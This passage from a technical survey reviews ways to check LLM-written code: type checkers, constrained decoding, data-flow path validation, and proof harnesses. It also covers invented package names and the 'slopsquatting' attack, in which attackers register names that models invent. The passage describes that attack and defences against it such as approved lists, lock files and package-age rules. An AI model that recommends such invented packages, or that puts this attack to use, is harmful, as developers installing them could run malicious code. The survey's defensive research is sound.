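The gap between the second and third columns is mostly due to faults that a tool can catch only by following data through the program. In pandas, averaging one column of a table can give a different type of result from averaging two, and that type determines which methods are available afterwards. Other faults are missed because the stubs are vague. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional array, but the stub doesn't specify this, and neither type checker reported an error when a model supplied a list of pairs.

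Static tools can't detect the remaining faults. Some depend on the contents of a data file, and some are errors in the benchmark's own tests. In 30% of the Odex cases and 27% of the BigCodeBench cases, the request didn't make clear what kind of output was needed, so the failure was partly due to the benchmark. The ceiling of 48.5–77% is therefore an estimate for these particular failures, based on people's judgement of what a better tool could do.

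The two papers' results differ so much mainly because they tested different mistakes. Khati and colleagues chose examples of the faults their checker targets, nearly all of which are visible in a single call. Miranda-Pena and colleagues took whatever went wrong when benchmark programs ran, including calls that passed the wrong type of data to real functions. The first paper's 88% is the better guide for a misspelled function in a well-known library, while the second paper's figures are more realistic for library errors in general.

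They are also dated, since Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old. The small models have between two and eight billion parameters. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder or easier to detect. Churilov's 2026 replication with newer models gives rates for packages, but not for functions or parameters.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also had o3-mini repair the faulty programs, with or without the type checkers' output. For GPT-4's programs on DS-1000, the share that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1% with Pyright's output and to 85.3% without any tool. The share that passed the tests rose only slightly, from 47.7% to 48.7% with Pyright's output and to 49.3% without any tool. Most of the repaired programs therefore ran but still gave wrong results.

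Repair didn't reliably remove invented features either. After repair with Pyright's output, invented features made up a smaller share of the remaining errors on DS-1000, but on Odex their share rose for five of the six models. A larger share means that the other errors were easier to repair, though the number of invented features may still have fallen. For example, if 10 of 50 errors are invented features, and repair fixes two of these and 30 of the others, the share rises from 20% to 44% (8 of 18).

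### Following types along a chain of calls

Many libraries are designed for chained calls, in which programmers call one method on the result of another. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such chains in Android code. The checker uses a list of each class's own and inherited methods, taken from the specification that comes with Android's development kit, so it needs only one lookup to check whether a class has a given method.

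The checker works through a chain of method calls from left to right. It determines the type of the first object, looks up the first method in that type's list, and uses the method's return type for the next lookup. One model-generated program called `setStreamType` on an object that builds audio settings. Tileria and colleagues found that this method belongs to an older class, so a search for the name alone would have accepted the call. The checker rejected it because the builder's type lacks that method.

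In the test, two open models, Qwen2.5 and Codestral, each attempted 51 tasks that required replacing an outdated Android function with a newer one. Of the 102 results, 47 contained invented names. The checker found 73% of these cases for Qwen2.5 and 90% for Codestral, with no false alarms. By the same calculation as before, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, because only 55 results had no invented names. GPT-5 mini judged the same code and found 67% of the cases for Qwen2.5 and 56% for Codestral, but between a third and a half of its warnings were wrong.

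Most of the missed cases involved parameters. If a model calls a real method with parameters that no version of it accepts, the checker finds the method's name in its list and misses the error. The checker also had trouble with callbacks, which are functions that the program supplies for the library to call later. A further 21 results contained no invented names but were wrong in ways that no list of names can catch, such as using a real constant in the wrong place.

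Tileria and colleagues also tried CodeBLEU, a common score for how closely generated code resembles a correct solution, but it did not distinguish results with invented names from those without. For Qwen2.5, the median score was 0.84 with invented names and 0.83 without them. One wrong name in an otherwise correct program barely changes the score, but it is enough to stop the program from compiling.

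### Blocking invalid names while the model writes

Constrained decoding tries to prevent invented names instead of finding them afterwards. At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to valid code and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If p_i is the model's probability for token i, the new probability is

p′_i = m_i p_i / Σ_j m_j p_j

Here m_i is 1 if the text so far, with token i added, can still become a valid program, and 0 if it can't. Suppose a model has written `pd.read_ex`. The token `cel` remains possible because it completes a real function, but `el` has a probability of zero, so the model can't write `pd.read_exel`.

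The valid names can come from a language server, the program that supplies the suggestions in a code editor. Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, used one for Java. When the model writes a dot after an object, the server lists the object's fields and methods, and the software allows only tokens that fit one of those names until the name is complete. With six attempts per task, this raised the compilation rate of SantaCoder, a small model, from 60% to 73%. The server analyzes the whole project and its libraries, including files created during the build, so it can supply names missing from the model's prompt.

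*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) applies the rule to types in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. In one example, a partial program ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. CodeLlama continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The constraint rules this out and allows `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. To save time, the software draws one token, tests it, and draws again only if the test fails, rather than testing every token in advance. With one small model, the first token drawn was valid 99.4% of the time.

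This method removed more than half of the compilation errors in newly written code. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms, and generation took 39–52% longer.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on the same six models and found that unconstrained programs passed more tests in almost every setting. With Qwen2.5 on one benchmark, for example, 81.5% passed without the constraint and 74.7% with it. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint to every program, while Mündler and colleagues used it only where an unconstrained program had failed to compile, so it couldn't harm programs that already compiled.

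The constraint does harm because the software covers only part of TypeScript and so rejects some valid code, such as imports and calls to functions defined further down in the file. A model blocked from writing one of these must continue with something less likely, and it sometimes produces aimless text until it runs out of time. Biagiola and colleagues also tested constraints on syntax alone. Complete rules raised the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one, but incomplete rules lowered it by up to 97%. It therefore seems safer to let the model write freely, check the result, and apply an incomplete constraint only to programs that fail.

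Even complete rules distort the model's probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros, while a string that starts with 1 may continue in any way. This allows 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model assigns every string the same probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. But both digits can begin a valid string, so the first digit is 0 half the time. The constraint then forces four more zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Similarly, if a model begins a function name that has only one valid ending, the constraint forces that ending, however low a probability the model gives it.

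Miranda-Pena and colleagues used their grammar to constrain the three small models. The share of programs with invented features fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and rose in three. The share of programs that passed the tests fell in six of the nine. The average response took 34.8 seconds with the grammar and 22.3 seconds without it. The grammar was incomplete because it contained only what the libraries' documentation mentioned.

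In one case, the task was to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart with a line from each point to the axis. The unconstrained model used the parameter `use_line_collection`, which exists in older versions of Matplotlib but not in the installed one. The constrained model used only real parameters, but none of them made the plot horizontal.

Constrained decoding also needs the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Mündler and colleagues noted in 2025 that commercial services didn't provide these, although some applied their own constraints to guarantee valid JSON. A pipeline that uses such a service has to check names after the model has written them.

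### Packages that don't exist

Before a program can call a library, somebody has to install the package that contains it. Python packages normally come from PyPI and JavaScript packages from npm, which are public registries where anyone can publish.

The name in an import statement isn't always the name of the package. For example, `import sklearn` requires the package `scikit-learn`. A checker that looks up import names in the registry will therefore reject some correct code. It also has to recognise modules that come with the language and need no package. In tests of eight small models, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured an invented-package rate of 24.7% for Python. Without a correction for standard modules, the rate would have been 32.3%.

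Churilov corrected a similar error. Earlier versions of the study used package lists from 2025 and treated the import names of real packages as invented. The current version checks every name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also compares the date of each package with the date the model named it. These changes lowered the rate for every model by about a fifth.

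*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of invented packages and examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models. The researchers identified the packages each sample needed by reading any installation commands and asking the model. They compared the names with complete lists from PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

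Churilov found rates of 3.6–5.0% for the best models of early 2026, making them about as reliable as the best commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in that comparison, had a rate of 4.8%, so open models are no longer always far behind. Tests of small models show that high rates are still common among models people can run on their own computers.

Many invented package names recur when the same prompt is run again. Spracklen and colleagues chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Choosing more likely tokens didn't help, because the invented name is often the model's most likely answer. Most of the names weren't misspellings. Only 13% were within one or two characters of a real package name, and almost half differed by six or more. About 9% of the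 invented Python packages existed on npm, the JavaScript registry, so the model had confused the two languages.

### When somebody registers the invented name

If nobody has published a package under an invented name, the installation fails and does little harm. But an attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the names it invents, and publish malicious packages under the ones that recur. This attack is called slopsquatting. The next time the model suggests one of those names, the package manager installs the attacker's package. Python and JavaScript packages can run code during installation, so the attack may succeed before the generated program starts.

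Looking up a package name in the registry is a weak defence because it catches invented names only until an attacker registers them, which is when they become harmful. *PackMonitor* (2026) uses constrained decoding to limit the model to package names listed in the registry. This approach has the same weakness if the list includes attackers' packages.

An early experiment suggested that people would install such packages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly recommended `huggingface-cli` instead of the correct name, `huggingface[cli]`. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these probably came from automated mirrors and security scanners, so the number of people who followed a model's advice is unknown.

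Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov found in answers from April 2026, 25 had been registered on PyPI or npm by November. One was an npm package that the registry removed because it contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers sometimes register names to protect them, so the number of attacks could be anywhere from one to about two dozen.

In April, Churilov accidentally published a list of names that all five models had invented, and the list stayed online for about six months. This provided an additional test, because attackers could have used the list to choose targets. Only one of the 104 names in the current version was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names. However, the test was too small to detect a moderate effect. If the normal rate is 1%, it could have detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

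Those 104 names are attractive to an attacker because one package could reach users of all five models. Collecting them isn't expensive, since Churilov's whole experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees. But an attacker couldn't register all of them, because four belong to a section of npm that only its owner can publish in, and PyPI blocks some names.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

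### Approved lists, lock files and package age

An approved list contains only packages that somebody has examined. A company can enforce it by running its own registry with only those packages, so that attempts to install any others fail. This is the most direct protection, because publishing a package doesn't put it on the list. Spracklen and colleagues call the approach blunt, since someone must keep the list up to date and developers will often need packages that aren't on it. In *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, published in Communications of the ACM, Spracklen recommends combining approved lists with changes to the model, such as further training on answers that contain only known good packages.

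Further training can make a model invent fewer packages but also make it worse at programming. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, it reduced the share of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7% for one DeepSeek model, but the model's score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Adding descriptions of suitable real packages to the prompt reduced the share less, to 12.2%. Supplying such information helped more in the 2026 tests of small models, where the share fell from 24.7% to 11.5%.

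A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a checksum computed from its contents. If the installer follows the file strictly, it refuses any package that isn't listed or has changed. This protects a project when other people or machines install it later. It doesn't help when a model adds a new package, because the package manager then writes the new name and its checksum into the lock file, whether the package is malicious or not. A pipeline can guard against this by installing only from the existing lock file and sending any change to it for review.

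Other checks use information about the package, such as its age, its number of downloads and whether it links to a real project. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a classifier that uses such information on code from models run locally. The classifier flagged 179 package names. Half of them existed, so a plain registry lookup would have accepted them. These included `pil` and `skimage`, which resemble the real packages Pillow and scikit-image. Some of the flagged packages may be legitimate, since one of them, `taskgraph`, belongs to Mozilla.

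Age is the simplest of these signals. Many malicious packages are discovered soon after publication, so a rule that rejects anything newer than a few weeks will avoid some of them, but it will also delay legitimate new packages. For names suggested by a model, the model's training cutoff date is a more useful limit. If a package first appeared after that date, it can't have been in the training data. Unless the name came from the prompt or a web search, the model probably invented it and somebody registered it later.

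The rule has to use the date of the package's first version, because a long-established package may have released an update yesterday. It can't catch an attacker who registered the name before the model's training ended. At least some of the 23 names with a history of malware were registered that early, and for those a pipeline needs the registries' records of removed packages.

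## Checking claimed execution order and data flow with a parser

Lookups in source code and registries confirm that names exist, but they can't test an answer's claims about them. Answer B passes every lookup on the example program, even though it wrongly has line 9 running before line 8. To reject B, a checker has to test how the answer connects the lines, so the model must describe that connection in a machine-readable form.

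### A path as evidence for each report

Models asked only to report bugs tend to report too many. When GPT-3.5 searched for null-pointer bugs (uses of a pointer that points to nothing) in Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs with known flaws, 184 of its 239 reports were false. *Sanitizing Large Language Models in Bug Detection with Data-Flow* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this count as a reason for building LLMSAN, a system that requires a data-flow path with every report. The prompt contains a few buggy programs, each with an explanation and a path, and the model must answer in the same form.

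A data-flow path is a list of k pairs:

(v_1, ℓ_1) → (v_2, ℓ_2) → … → (v_k, ℓ_k)

Here v_i is a variable or expression, and ℓ_i is a line that defines or uses it. Each arrow represents a claim that the value on its left directly affects the value on its right. The first pair is the source, where the dangerous value originates, and the last is the sink, where it does harm.

In the example program, answers C and D share this path:

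(`parse_len(hdr)`, 8) → (`n`, 8) → (`n`, 9) → (`n`, 2) → (`n`, 4)

The fourth pair is the parameter of `copy_body`, which is also called `n`. Answer B instead contains the step (`n`, 9) → (`n`, 8).

Each arrow is a claim about at most two functions, so a checker can test it without examining the whole program. One false arrow refutes the path but doesn't show that the code is safe, because a model can find a real bug and get the path wrong. In one Juliet program, Claude 3 traced a null value from line 49 to line 55, where the program uses it and crashes. Line 49 never runs, but line 43 sets the same variable to null, and that value does reach line 55. LLMSAN failed to reject the false path. Rejecting it would also have discarded a correct warning about line 55, unless the model had reported the path from line 43 separately.

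Some claims don't fit the format. C and D differ only in the header's value, and the pairs have no place for a value. A memory leak is also hard to express because the bug is that the program never releases the memory, and a list of steps can't show that something never happens.

### LLMSAN's four checks

LLMSAN tests each path in four ways and drops the report if any test fails.

| Check | Question | Method |
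|---|---|---|
| Type | Are the source and sink the same kinds of expression as in the prompt's examples? | parser |
| Order | Can each line run before the next one in the path? | parser |
| Function | Can the source produce a dangerous value, and can the sink misuse it? | model |
| Reachability | Can the value get from each pair to the next? | model |

Wang and colleagues illustrate the checks with division by zero in Java. In their example prompt, every zero comes from a number written in the code or from a function call such as `parseInt(arg)`. The type check therefore rejects a path that starts at a plain variable. A path that starts at `parseInt("123")` passes the type check, since this is a function call, but the function check should reject it because the call always returns 123.

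The reachability check is for cases where a condition blocks a value. If a division is inside `if (x != 0)`, the line that sets `x` to zero can run before the division, but the zero can't reach it. The model answers one question for each arrow and receives only the one or two functions that contain the arrow's two pairs. The five-pair path of C and D would need four such questions and two more about its end points.

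The order check rejects answer B because no path in `handle` leads from line 9 back to line 8. Answers C and D pass because the program can run lines 8, 9, 2 and 4 in that order whenever `n` is at most 64.

The two model-based checks should also accept C and D, since a number from the header can reach `memcpy`. However, a model may reject the path if it treats the test on line 3 as blocking every dangerous number, and the pipeline then loses the real bug in D.

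### What "before" means with loops and calls

The simplest order check would compare line numbers and reject any step to an earlier line. It would also reject C and D, because the call on line 9 leads back to line 2. A better check uses a control-flow graph, which has a node for every statement and an arrow to each statement that can run next. Line a can run before line b if a route along the arrows leads from a to b. With ⪯ for "can run before", a valid path must satisfy

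ℓ_i ⪯ ℓ_(i+1) for every i from 1 to k − 1

Wang and colleagues call ⪯ a partial order. In a partial order, two different lines can't each come before the other, but in a loop they can:

```c
1  int prev = 1;
2  while (more()) {
3      send(100 / prev);
4      prev = read_num();
5  }
```

If `read_num` returns 0 on line 4, the next pass through the loop divides by it on line 3. The step (`prev`, 4) → (`prev`, 3) describes a real bug, even though line 3 also runs before line 4. Because the loop can repeat, the order check has to accept steps in both directions, so it can no longer detect model output that mixes up the two lines.

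Suppose the programmer moves `int prev = 1;` to the top of the loop's body. Every pass now starts with 1, so the 0 never reaches the division. The assignment of 0 can still run before the division, one pass earlier, so the order check still accepts the step. Compilers use a stricter test called reaching definitions, which requires some route from the assignment to the use with no other assignment to the same variable. This test is practical for simple local variables, but pointers make it much harder because a program can change a variable through a pointer without mentioning the variable's name.

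Repeated calls have a similar effect. If a server calls `handle` once for each message, line 9 of one call runs before line 8 of the next. A checker using a graph that joins all calls and returns would find this route and accept answer B. But `n` is a local variable, and each call creates a new one, so the checker has to look for routes within a single call. For a global variable, which keeps its value between calls, it also has to allow routes that run from one call into the next.

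The order check can also reject a real bug when the graph is missing an arrow. In the audio driver with the 64-bit integer bug, Li and colleagues show that the kernel reaches the faulty function through a pointer, with the call `kctl->put(kctl, control)`. A syntax tree contains this call but doesn't show which function the pointer leads to. If the checker treats the missing arrow as an impossible order, it rejects a correct path, so it is safer to report the order as "unresolved".

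LLMSAN's parser-based program takes branches, loops and calls into account, but Wang and colleagues don't explain how it computes execution order. It handles simple cases correctly in their published examples, rejecting one path that went from line 69 back to line 56 in code without a loop and another that connected two functions that never call each other.

### How the type check can reject a real bug

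Wang and colleagues describe both parser-based checks as sound, which would mean that they never reject a valid path. The type check is sound only if the prompt's examples include every kind of source and sink that a real bug can have.

In the example program, the path for answer D starts with `parse_len(hdr)`, a function call, but a model could just as reasonably start one step earlier, with the parameter `hdr` on line 6. If the sources in the prompt's examples are all function calls, the type check accepts the first version and rejects the second, although both describe the same overflow. In Java, an integer field that the programmer never sets has the value 0, so a division by zero can start at a field declaration that contains neither a number literal nor a call.

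The parser reliably identifies the type of each expression, but the inference that an unfamiliar type must be wrong is less reliable. On Juliet this inference is fairly safe, because its programs follow templates and a few examples can cover most of them. The type check also rejected no valid paths in LLMSAN's tests on 39 real Android malware apps. However, LLMSAN's main selling point is that users can write their own examples, and those users cannot know which types they have left out. A list of permitted types for each kind of bug would make the assumption explicit, and the pipeline could keep reports with unlisted types for review.

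### LLMSAN compared with a model that checks itself

For the main test, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 Juliet programs for each of five types of bug. The checks raised the average precision of GPT-4's reports from 69.04% to 91.03% and lowered recall only slightly, from 74.40% to 74.00%, but they nearly doubled the cost.

The researchers also had GPT-4 judge its own paths, with a direct question, with step-by-step reasoning, and with a majority vote over five reasoned answers. The table gives percentages as averages over the five bug types and counts as totals.

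| Method | False paths removed (of 177) | Average | True paths removed (of 372) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSAN | 138 | 78.24% | 2 | 0.57% |
| Direct question | 56 | 22.44% | 53 | 14.64% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68 | 26.99% | 23 | 8.05% |
| Majority vote of five | 58 | 21.24% | 18 | 6.67% |

(For step-by-step reasoning, the paper gives an average of 36.28% of false paths removed, but its results for the five bug types average 26.99%.)

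The vote's results varied by bug type. All 18 true paths it removed were path-traversal bugs, in which an attacker gains access to files outside the permitted folder. These were a third of the true paths GPT-4 had reported for that type. The vote removed no false paths for two other types, while LLMSAN removed more than half of the false paths for every type.

Two of LLMSAN's four checks, the function check and the reachability check, also query the model, so its results don't prove that a parser is better than a model. For null-pointer bugs, LLMSAN removed 46 of the 68 false paths. The type check caught 16, the order check 8, the function check 32 and the reachability check 26, with some paths failing several checks. The two parser-based checks therefore caught at most 24, so at least 22 of the 46 failed only the checks that query the model.

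The majority vote removed 37 false null-pointer paths and no true ones, so the parser-based checks alone would have done worse than the vote on this type of bug. Much of LLMSAN's advantage here must come from using narrow questions about small excerpts, whereas the self-checks used questions about the whole path.

The order check mattered more on the Android apps, where it caught 42% of the paths that LLMSAN removed for GPT-4, 24% for GPT-3.5 and 27% for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. It removed no valid paths for any model. However, the reachability check caught more false paths than the order check for every model.

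The paper gives LLMSAN's precision on these apps, a benchmark called TaintBench, as 44.04%, but its own counts of 48 valid paths out of 89 reported give 53.93%. A precision of 44.04% would require 109 reports. The higher precision is probably right, because the paper's figure for the share of false paths removed, 75.88%, is consistent with 89 reports. Without the checks, GPT-4 would have reported 218 paths, for a precision of 22%. But the 48 valid paths are only about a quarter of the benchmark's 203 known data leaks.

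These checks can't find bugs that the model missed. For division by zero on Juliet, LLMSAN removed 164 of GPT-3.5's 200 false paths, but GPT-3.5 had found no real bugs, so the remaining 36 reports were all wrong.

### Testing how named variables relate

*GPTScan* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system, asked the model for less than a full path. It looked for ten types of logic flaw in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. GPT-3.5 first answered yes-or-no questions about whether a function matched the description of a flaw. It then had to name the key variables or statements and briefly describe each one. GPTScan dropped the finding if a name didn't exist in the function's context or a description didn't fit the question.

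Static analysis then tested the remaining findings in one or two of four ways, depending on the flaw:

- **Data dependence:** whether one named value affects another.
- **Comparison:** whether the code compares two values in a condition.
- **Order:** which of two statements runs first.
- **Argument control:** whether a user can choose a value that the code passes to a function.

In one real contract, a function for transferring tokens updated users' balances before recording their claims to rewards, when it should have recorded the claims first. The mistake allowed a user to steal all the rewards. GPT-3.5 could recognise the two operations but had trouble with the concept of "before", and it could also report the corrected version as faulty. The order test only has to determine which statement comes first. It looks for an order that can occur and is itself the bug, whereas LLMSAN checks the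 model's evidence for orders that cannot occur.

On Web3Bugs, a set of 72 large contract projects, the static tests reduced flagged functions from 647 to 221, a cut of 65.84%. Sun and colleagues call this a cut in false positives, but the counts include real bugs, and some functions are counted more than once because GPTScan also analyses them together with their callers. The two flaws defined by a wrong execution order accounted for 187 of the 426 removals, with their totals falling from 150 to 11 and from 49 to 1.

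The tests also removed three real bugs, which lowered GPTScan's recall on Web3Bugs from 90% (43 of the 48 known bugs) to 83% (40 bugs). GPTScan missed a fourth bug because of a compilation problem, and the model failed to identify the other four. The final reports also contained 30 false alarms.

GPTScan missed twelve flaws across Web3Bugs and a smaller set of contracts. Seven were of two types that it missed mainly because it lacks alias analysis, which works out when two names refer to the same data. Without it, the dependence test can miss a real connection between two values and drop the finding. GPTScan's comparison test is also incomplete, which can cause false alarms about unauthorised transfers, where the bug is a missing permission check. If the check is in another function, GPTScan doesn't find it and wrongly reports a bug.

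### Checking each step during the search

LLMSAN and GPTScan used models that are now several generations old, but newer systems still test the model's evidence. *RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the order check into the search. It uses a parser to find possible sources, such as places where a program sets a pointer to null. It then gives the model one function at a time and asks where the value goes along each possible route. If the value leaves the function through a call or a return, RepoAudit continues in the next function, up to a limit of four.

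RepoAudit uses a parser-based program to check the order of each step before storing it. Unlike checking finished reports, this prevents a false step from leading the search into further functions and becoming part of several reports.

When a path is complete, RepoAudit prompts the model to check whether the conditions along it contradict each other. This check can distinguish answer C from answer D if the report includes the header's value. Answer C requires `n` to be 100 on line 8 and at most 64 on line 3, which is impossible. Answer D requires `n` to be −1 and at most 64, which is possible. For simple conditions, a solver (a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all be true) could do this check instead of the model.

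With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit reported 40 real bugs and 11 false ones in 15 projects, a precision of 78%. The projects averaged 251,000 lines, and each took less than half an hour and cost $2.54. Without the two validation steps, the system reported the same 40 real bugs but 38 false ones. (The appendix text gives 31, but the table and the stated 245% increase both give 38.) Guo and colleagues switched off both steps together, so it is unknown how many of the 27 extra false reports the order check would have removed by itself.

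More capable models improved the results. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each found 46 real bugs, with six and seven false reports respectively. In nine further projects, RepoAudit found 185 bugs, of which developers confirmed or fixed 174, but two projects, libuv and memcached, accounted for more than 80% of them.

A path check can't rule out a false alarm when the necessary information is outside the functions on the path. In one remaining false alarm, from a network-routing program, a function returns null if it receives no name, and the caller uses the result without testing it. The path is in the right order and its conditions seem consistent. But the name comes from a configuration file, and a separate set of rules, which doesn't appear in those functions, guarantees that the file contains a name.

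Models also still make errors in the path itself. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested RepoAudit and several other tools and found that models often fail to work out the execution order in code with complex branches and loops. Mistakes in the extracted path can carry over into the verdict. When RepoAudit used stronger models, some kinds of error made up a smaller share of its mistakes, while misjudgements about what a particular point in the program does made up a much larger share.

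*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) extends the checking to the model's whole written argument. The model must declare the relevant operations and paths, then give a step-by-step trace. An eight-stage audit compares the declarations with the syntax tree, the trace with the declarations, and the verdict with the earlier findings. One stage looks for steps in code that can never run, but only detects them when the syntax alone shows that the code is unreachable. The paper leaves a more accurate test, based on a control-flow graph, for future work. Even that graph wouldn't be enough for the Juliet path that LLMSAN missed, because line 49 is in the "else" branch of a test that always succeeds, and a control-flow graph normally includes both branches. LLMSAN's prompts left out the short function that decides the test, so the model also lacked the information needed to rule out the path.

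### Starting from an analyser's path

A model can't invent a data-flow path if a static analyser supplies it. *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in BugLens, which receives warnings from tools that trace untrusted input through the kernel. These tools find many connections but mostly don't check whether the code makes the input safe along the way, and about 90% of their warnings are false. BugLens accepts the reported path and uses a model to assess the conditions along it.

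BugLens first has the model work out what would happen if an attacker could set the value at the sink to any number. In this step the model must ignore every safety check in the code, so it can't dismiss a bug because of a check that doesn't work. With OpenAI's o3-mini, this step alone removed 60 of 98 false warnings about audio drivers and none of the 22 real bugs.

For the remaining warnings, the model works out which conditions lead to the sink, collects the checks along the path, and describes the effect of each check as a condition and a resulting range. For line 3 of the example program, the result would look like this:

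| Condition | Effect | Range of `n` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `n` > 64 | the function returns | – |
| `n` ≤ 64 | the copy goes ahead | −2^31 to 64 |

Finally, the model uses the range to classify the operation as safe or unsafe. Here the operation is unsafe because the range includes negative numbers. Writing out the range makes answer D easier to find, but the model must still account for `memcpy` converting −1 to a huge positive number.

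On 251 warnings from Suture, a research analyser for kernels, BugLens reduced the false alarms from 227 to 9 and kept all 24 real bugs. Precision rose from 0.10 to 0.72. People had dismissed four of the 24 bugs in an earlier manual review.

The perfect recall is less convincing because the researchers designed part of the guidance after seeing which real bugs the model had missed, and because o3-mini was the best of the six models they tried. With the same full guidance on the audio-driver warnings, Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded 12 of the 22 real bugs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet discarded 13.

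A 2026 retest by several of the same researchers confirmed the problem. Li and colleagues ran BugLens on their 200 Android driver warnings. With either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, it removed 127 of the 160 false alarms but also 14 of the 40 confirmed bugs. With GLM-5.1, it removed 17 confirmed bugs. The researchers had switched off the step that assesses what harm an attacker could do, because they were testing only whether the reported error could occur. The losses therefore came from the models' judgement of the conditions.

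Static analysis can also extract the conditions along a path, as in LLM4PFA, which Du and colleagues describe. A model then judges whether the value can get from source to sink. The model has less to find, but it still makes the final decision. Li and colleagues' 2026 system instead keeps the analyser's path fixed and uses that path to test a harness that the model writes. Only a proof about that harness can dismiss the warning.

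## Testing a claim by formal proof or by running the code

To tell answer C from answer D, one must work out what the code does when the header is 100 and when it is −1, and language models often get such details wrong. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where Gemini called the access `x[index]` safe because the code first tests `index < len`. A negative index passes that test, just as −1 passes line 3 of the example program.

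A pipeline can instead have the model write a harness that sets up the relevant code, then use a prover, a solver or a test run to determine what the code does. The model can still make mistakes, but they will be in the harness, which other programs can check.

### A harness for `copy_body`

CBMC, a checker for C programs, can analyse this harness together with the example program:

```c
void *memcpy(void *dst, const void *src, size_t size) {
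    assert(size <= 64);
    return dst;
}
void harness(void) {
    char dst[64], src[64];
    int n = nondet_int();
    copy_body(dst, src, n);
}
```

The function `nondet_int` has no body, and CBMC treats its result as any possible `int`. The harness also replaces `memcpy` with a stand-in that copies nothing and only tests the size it receives.

CBMC takes the conditions for reaching the assertion, adds the opposite of what the assertion requires, and has a solver look for a value that satisfies everything:

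n ≤ 64 and size(n) > 64

Here size(n) is n after the conversion to an unsigned type, which adds 2^64 if n is negative. The solver returns n = −1. (Any other negative number would also do.) Adding a condition on n to the harness changes the result:

| Condition on `n` | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| none | violation at n = −1 | confirms answer D |
| n = 100 | no violation | refutes answer C |
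| n ≥ 0 | no violation | "proves" unsafe code safe |

The single line `__CPROVER_assume(n >= 0);`, placed before the call to `copy_body`, adds the condition n ≥ 0. The solver's result is then correct for the harness, because no number from 0 to 64 overflows the buffer. But `handle` passes on whatever `atoi` returns, including −1. A model could easily add this assumption, since lengths aren't normally negative.

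For n = 100, the solver finds no violation because `copy_body` returns before it reaches `memcpy`, so the assertion never runs. A faulty harness that never reached `memcpy` would give the same result.

A reported violation can be misleading too. If `handle` rejected negative numbers before line 9, this harness would still report n = −1, which would be a false alarm. The example program has no such check, so the report is correct.

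### How a proof can miss a bug

CBMC uses bounded model checking, which unrolls every loop a fixed number of times because the solver needs a formula without loops. In *AutoSOUP*, Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026) give an example of a loop that fills a ten-entry array but runs once too often. Only the eleventh pass writes past the end, so CBMC misses the bug if it unrolls the loop fewer than eleven times. The function that supplies the number of entries is outside the harness, so the harness needs a stand-in for it. A stand-in that can return 10 exposes the bug, but CBMC misses it if the stand-in returns only smaller numbers.

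Raising a loop's iteration limit isn't always possible, because large limits can exhaust the checker's memory (*HarnessLLM*, 2026). But CBMC can test whether a loop could have continued past its limit. With this test on, a limit that is too low causes a failure instead of a false proof.

The assertion itself may be wrong. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined 2,005 proof set-ups, or harnesses, from 24 open-source projects, most of them apparently written by people. They found faulty specifications in 35 harnesses. One was supposed to check that a function had left an array unchanged, but it saved the array's address instead of its contents and so compared the array with itself. Another selected inputs with the condition `addr != A || addr != B`. Every address satisfies this condition, since none can equal both A and B, which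 left no inputs for the proof of normal behaviour. These two mistakes and an error in operator precedence affected 21 harnesses, all of which passed verification.

*AutoSOUP* uses a language model to build harnesses, and it checks assumptions against the surrounding program. It starts with few restrictions. When CBMC reports a violation, a model proposes a condition that would prevent it, and the system then examines the function's callers. In the example program, the model would propose n ≥ 0 to prevent the violation at n = −1. But the caller, `handle`, doesn't guarantee this condition, so the system should report a real bug instead of adding the assumption.

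However, a model also judges whether the callers guarantee the condition, so a misreading can still hide a bug. In tests on embedded operating systems, *AutoSOUP* exposed two-thirds of the known vulnerabilities that Amusuo and colleagues had put back into the code.

### Evident's restrictions on harnesses

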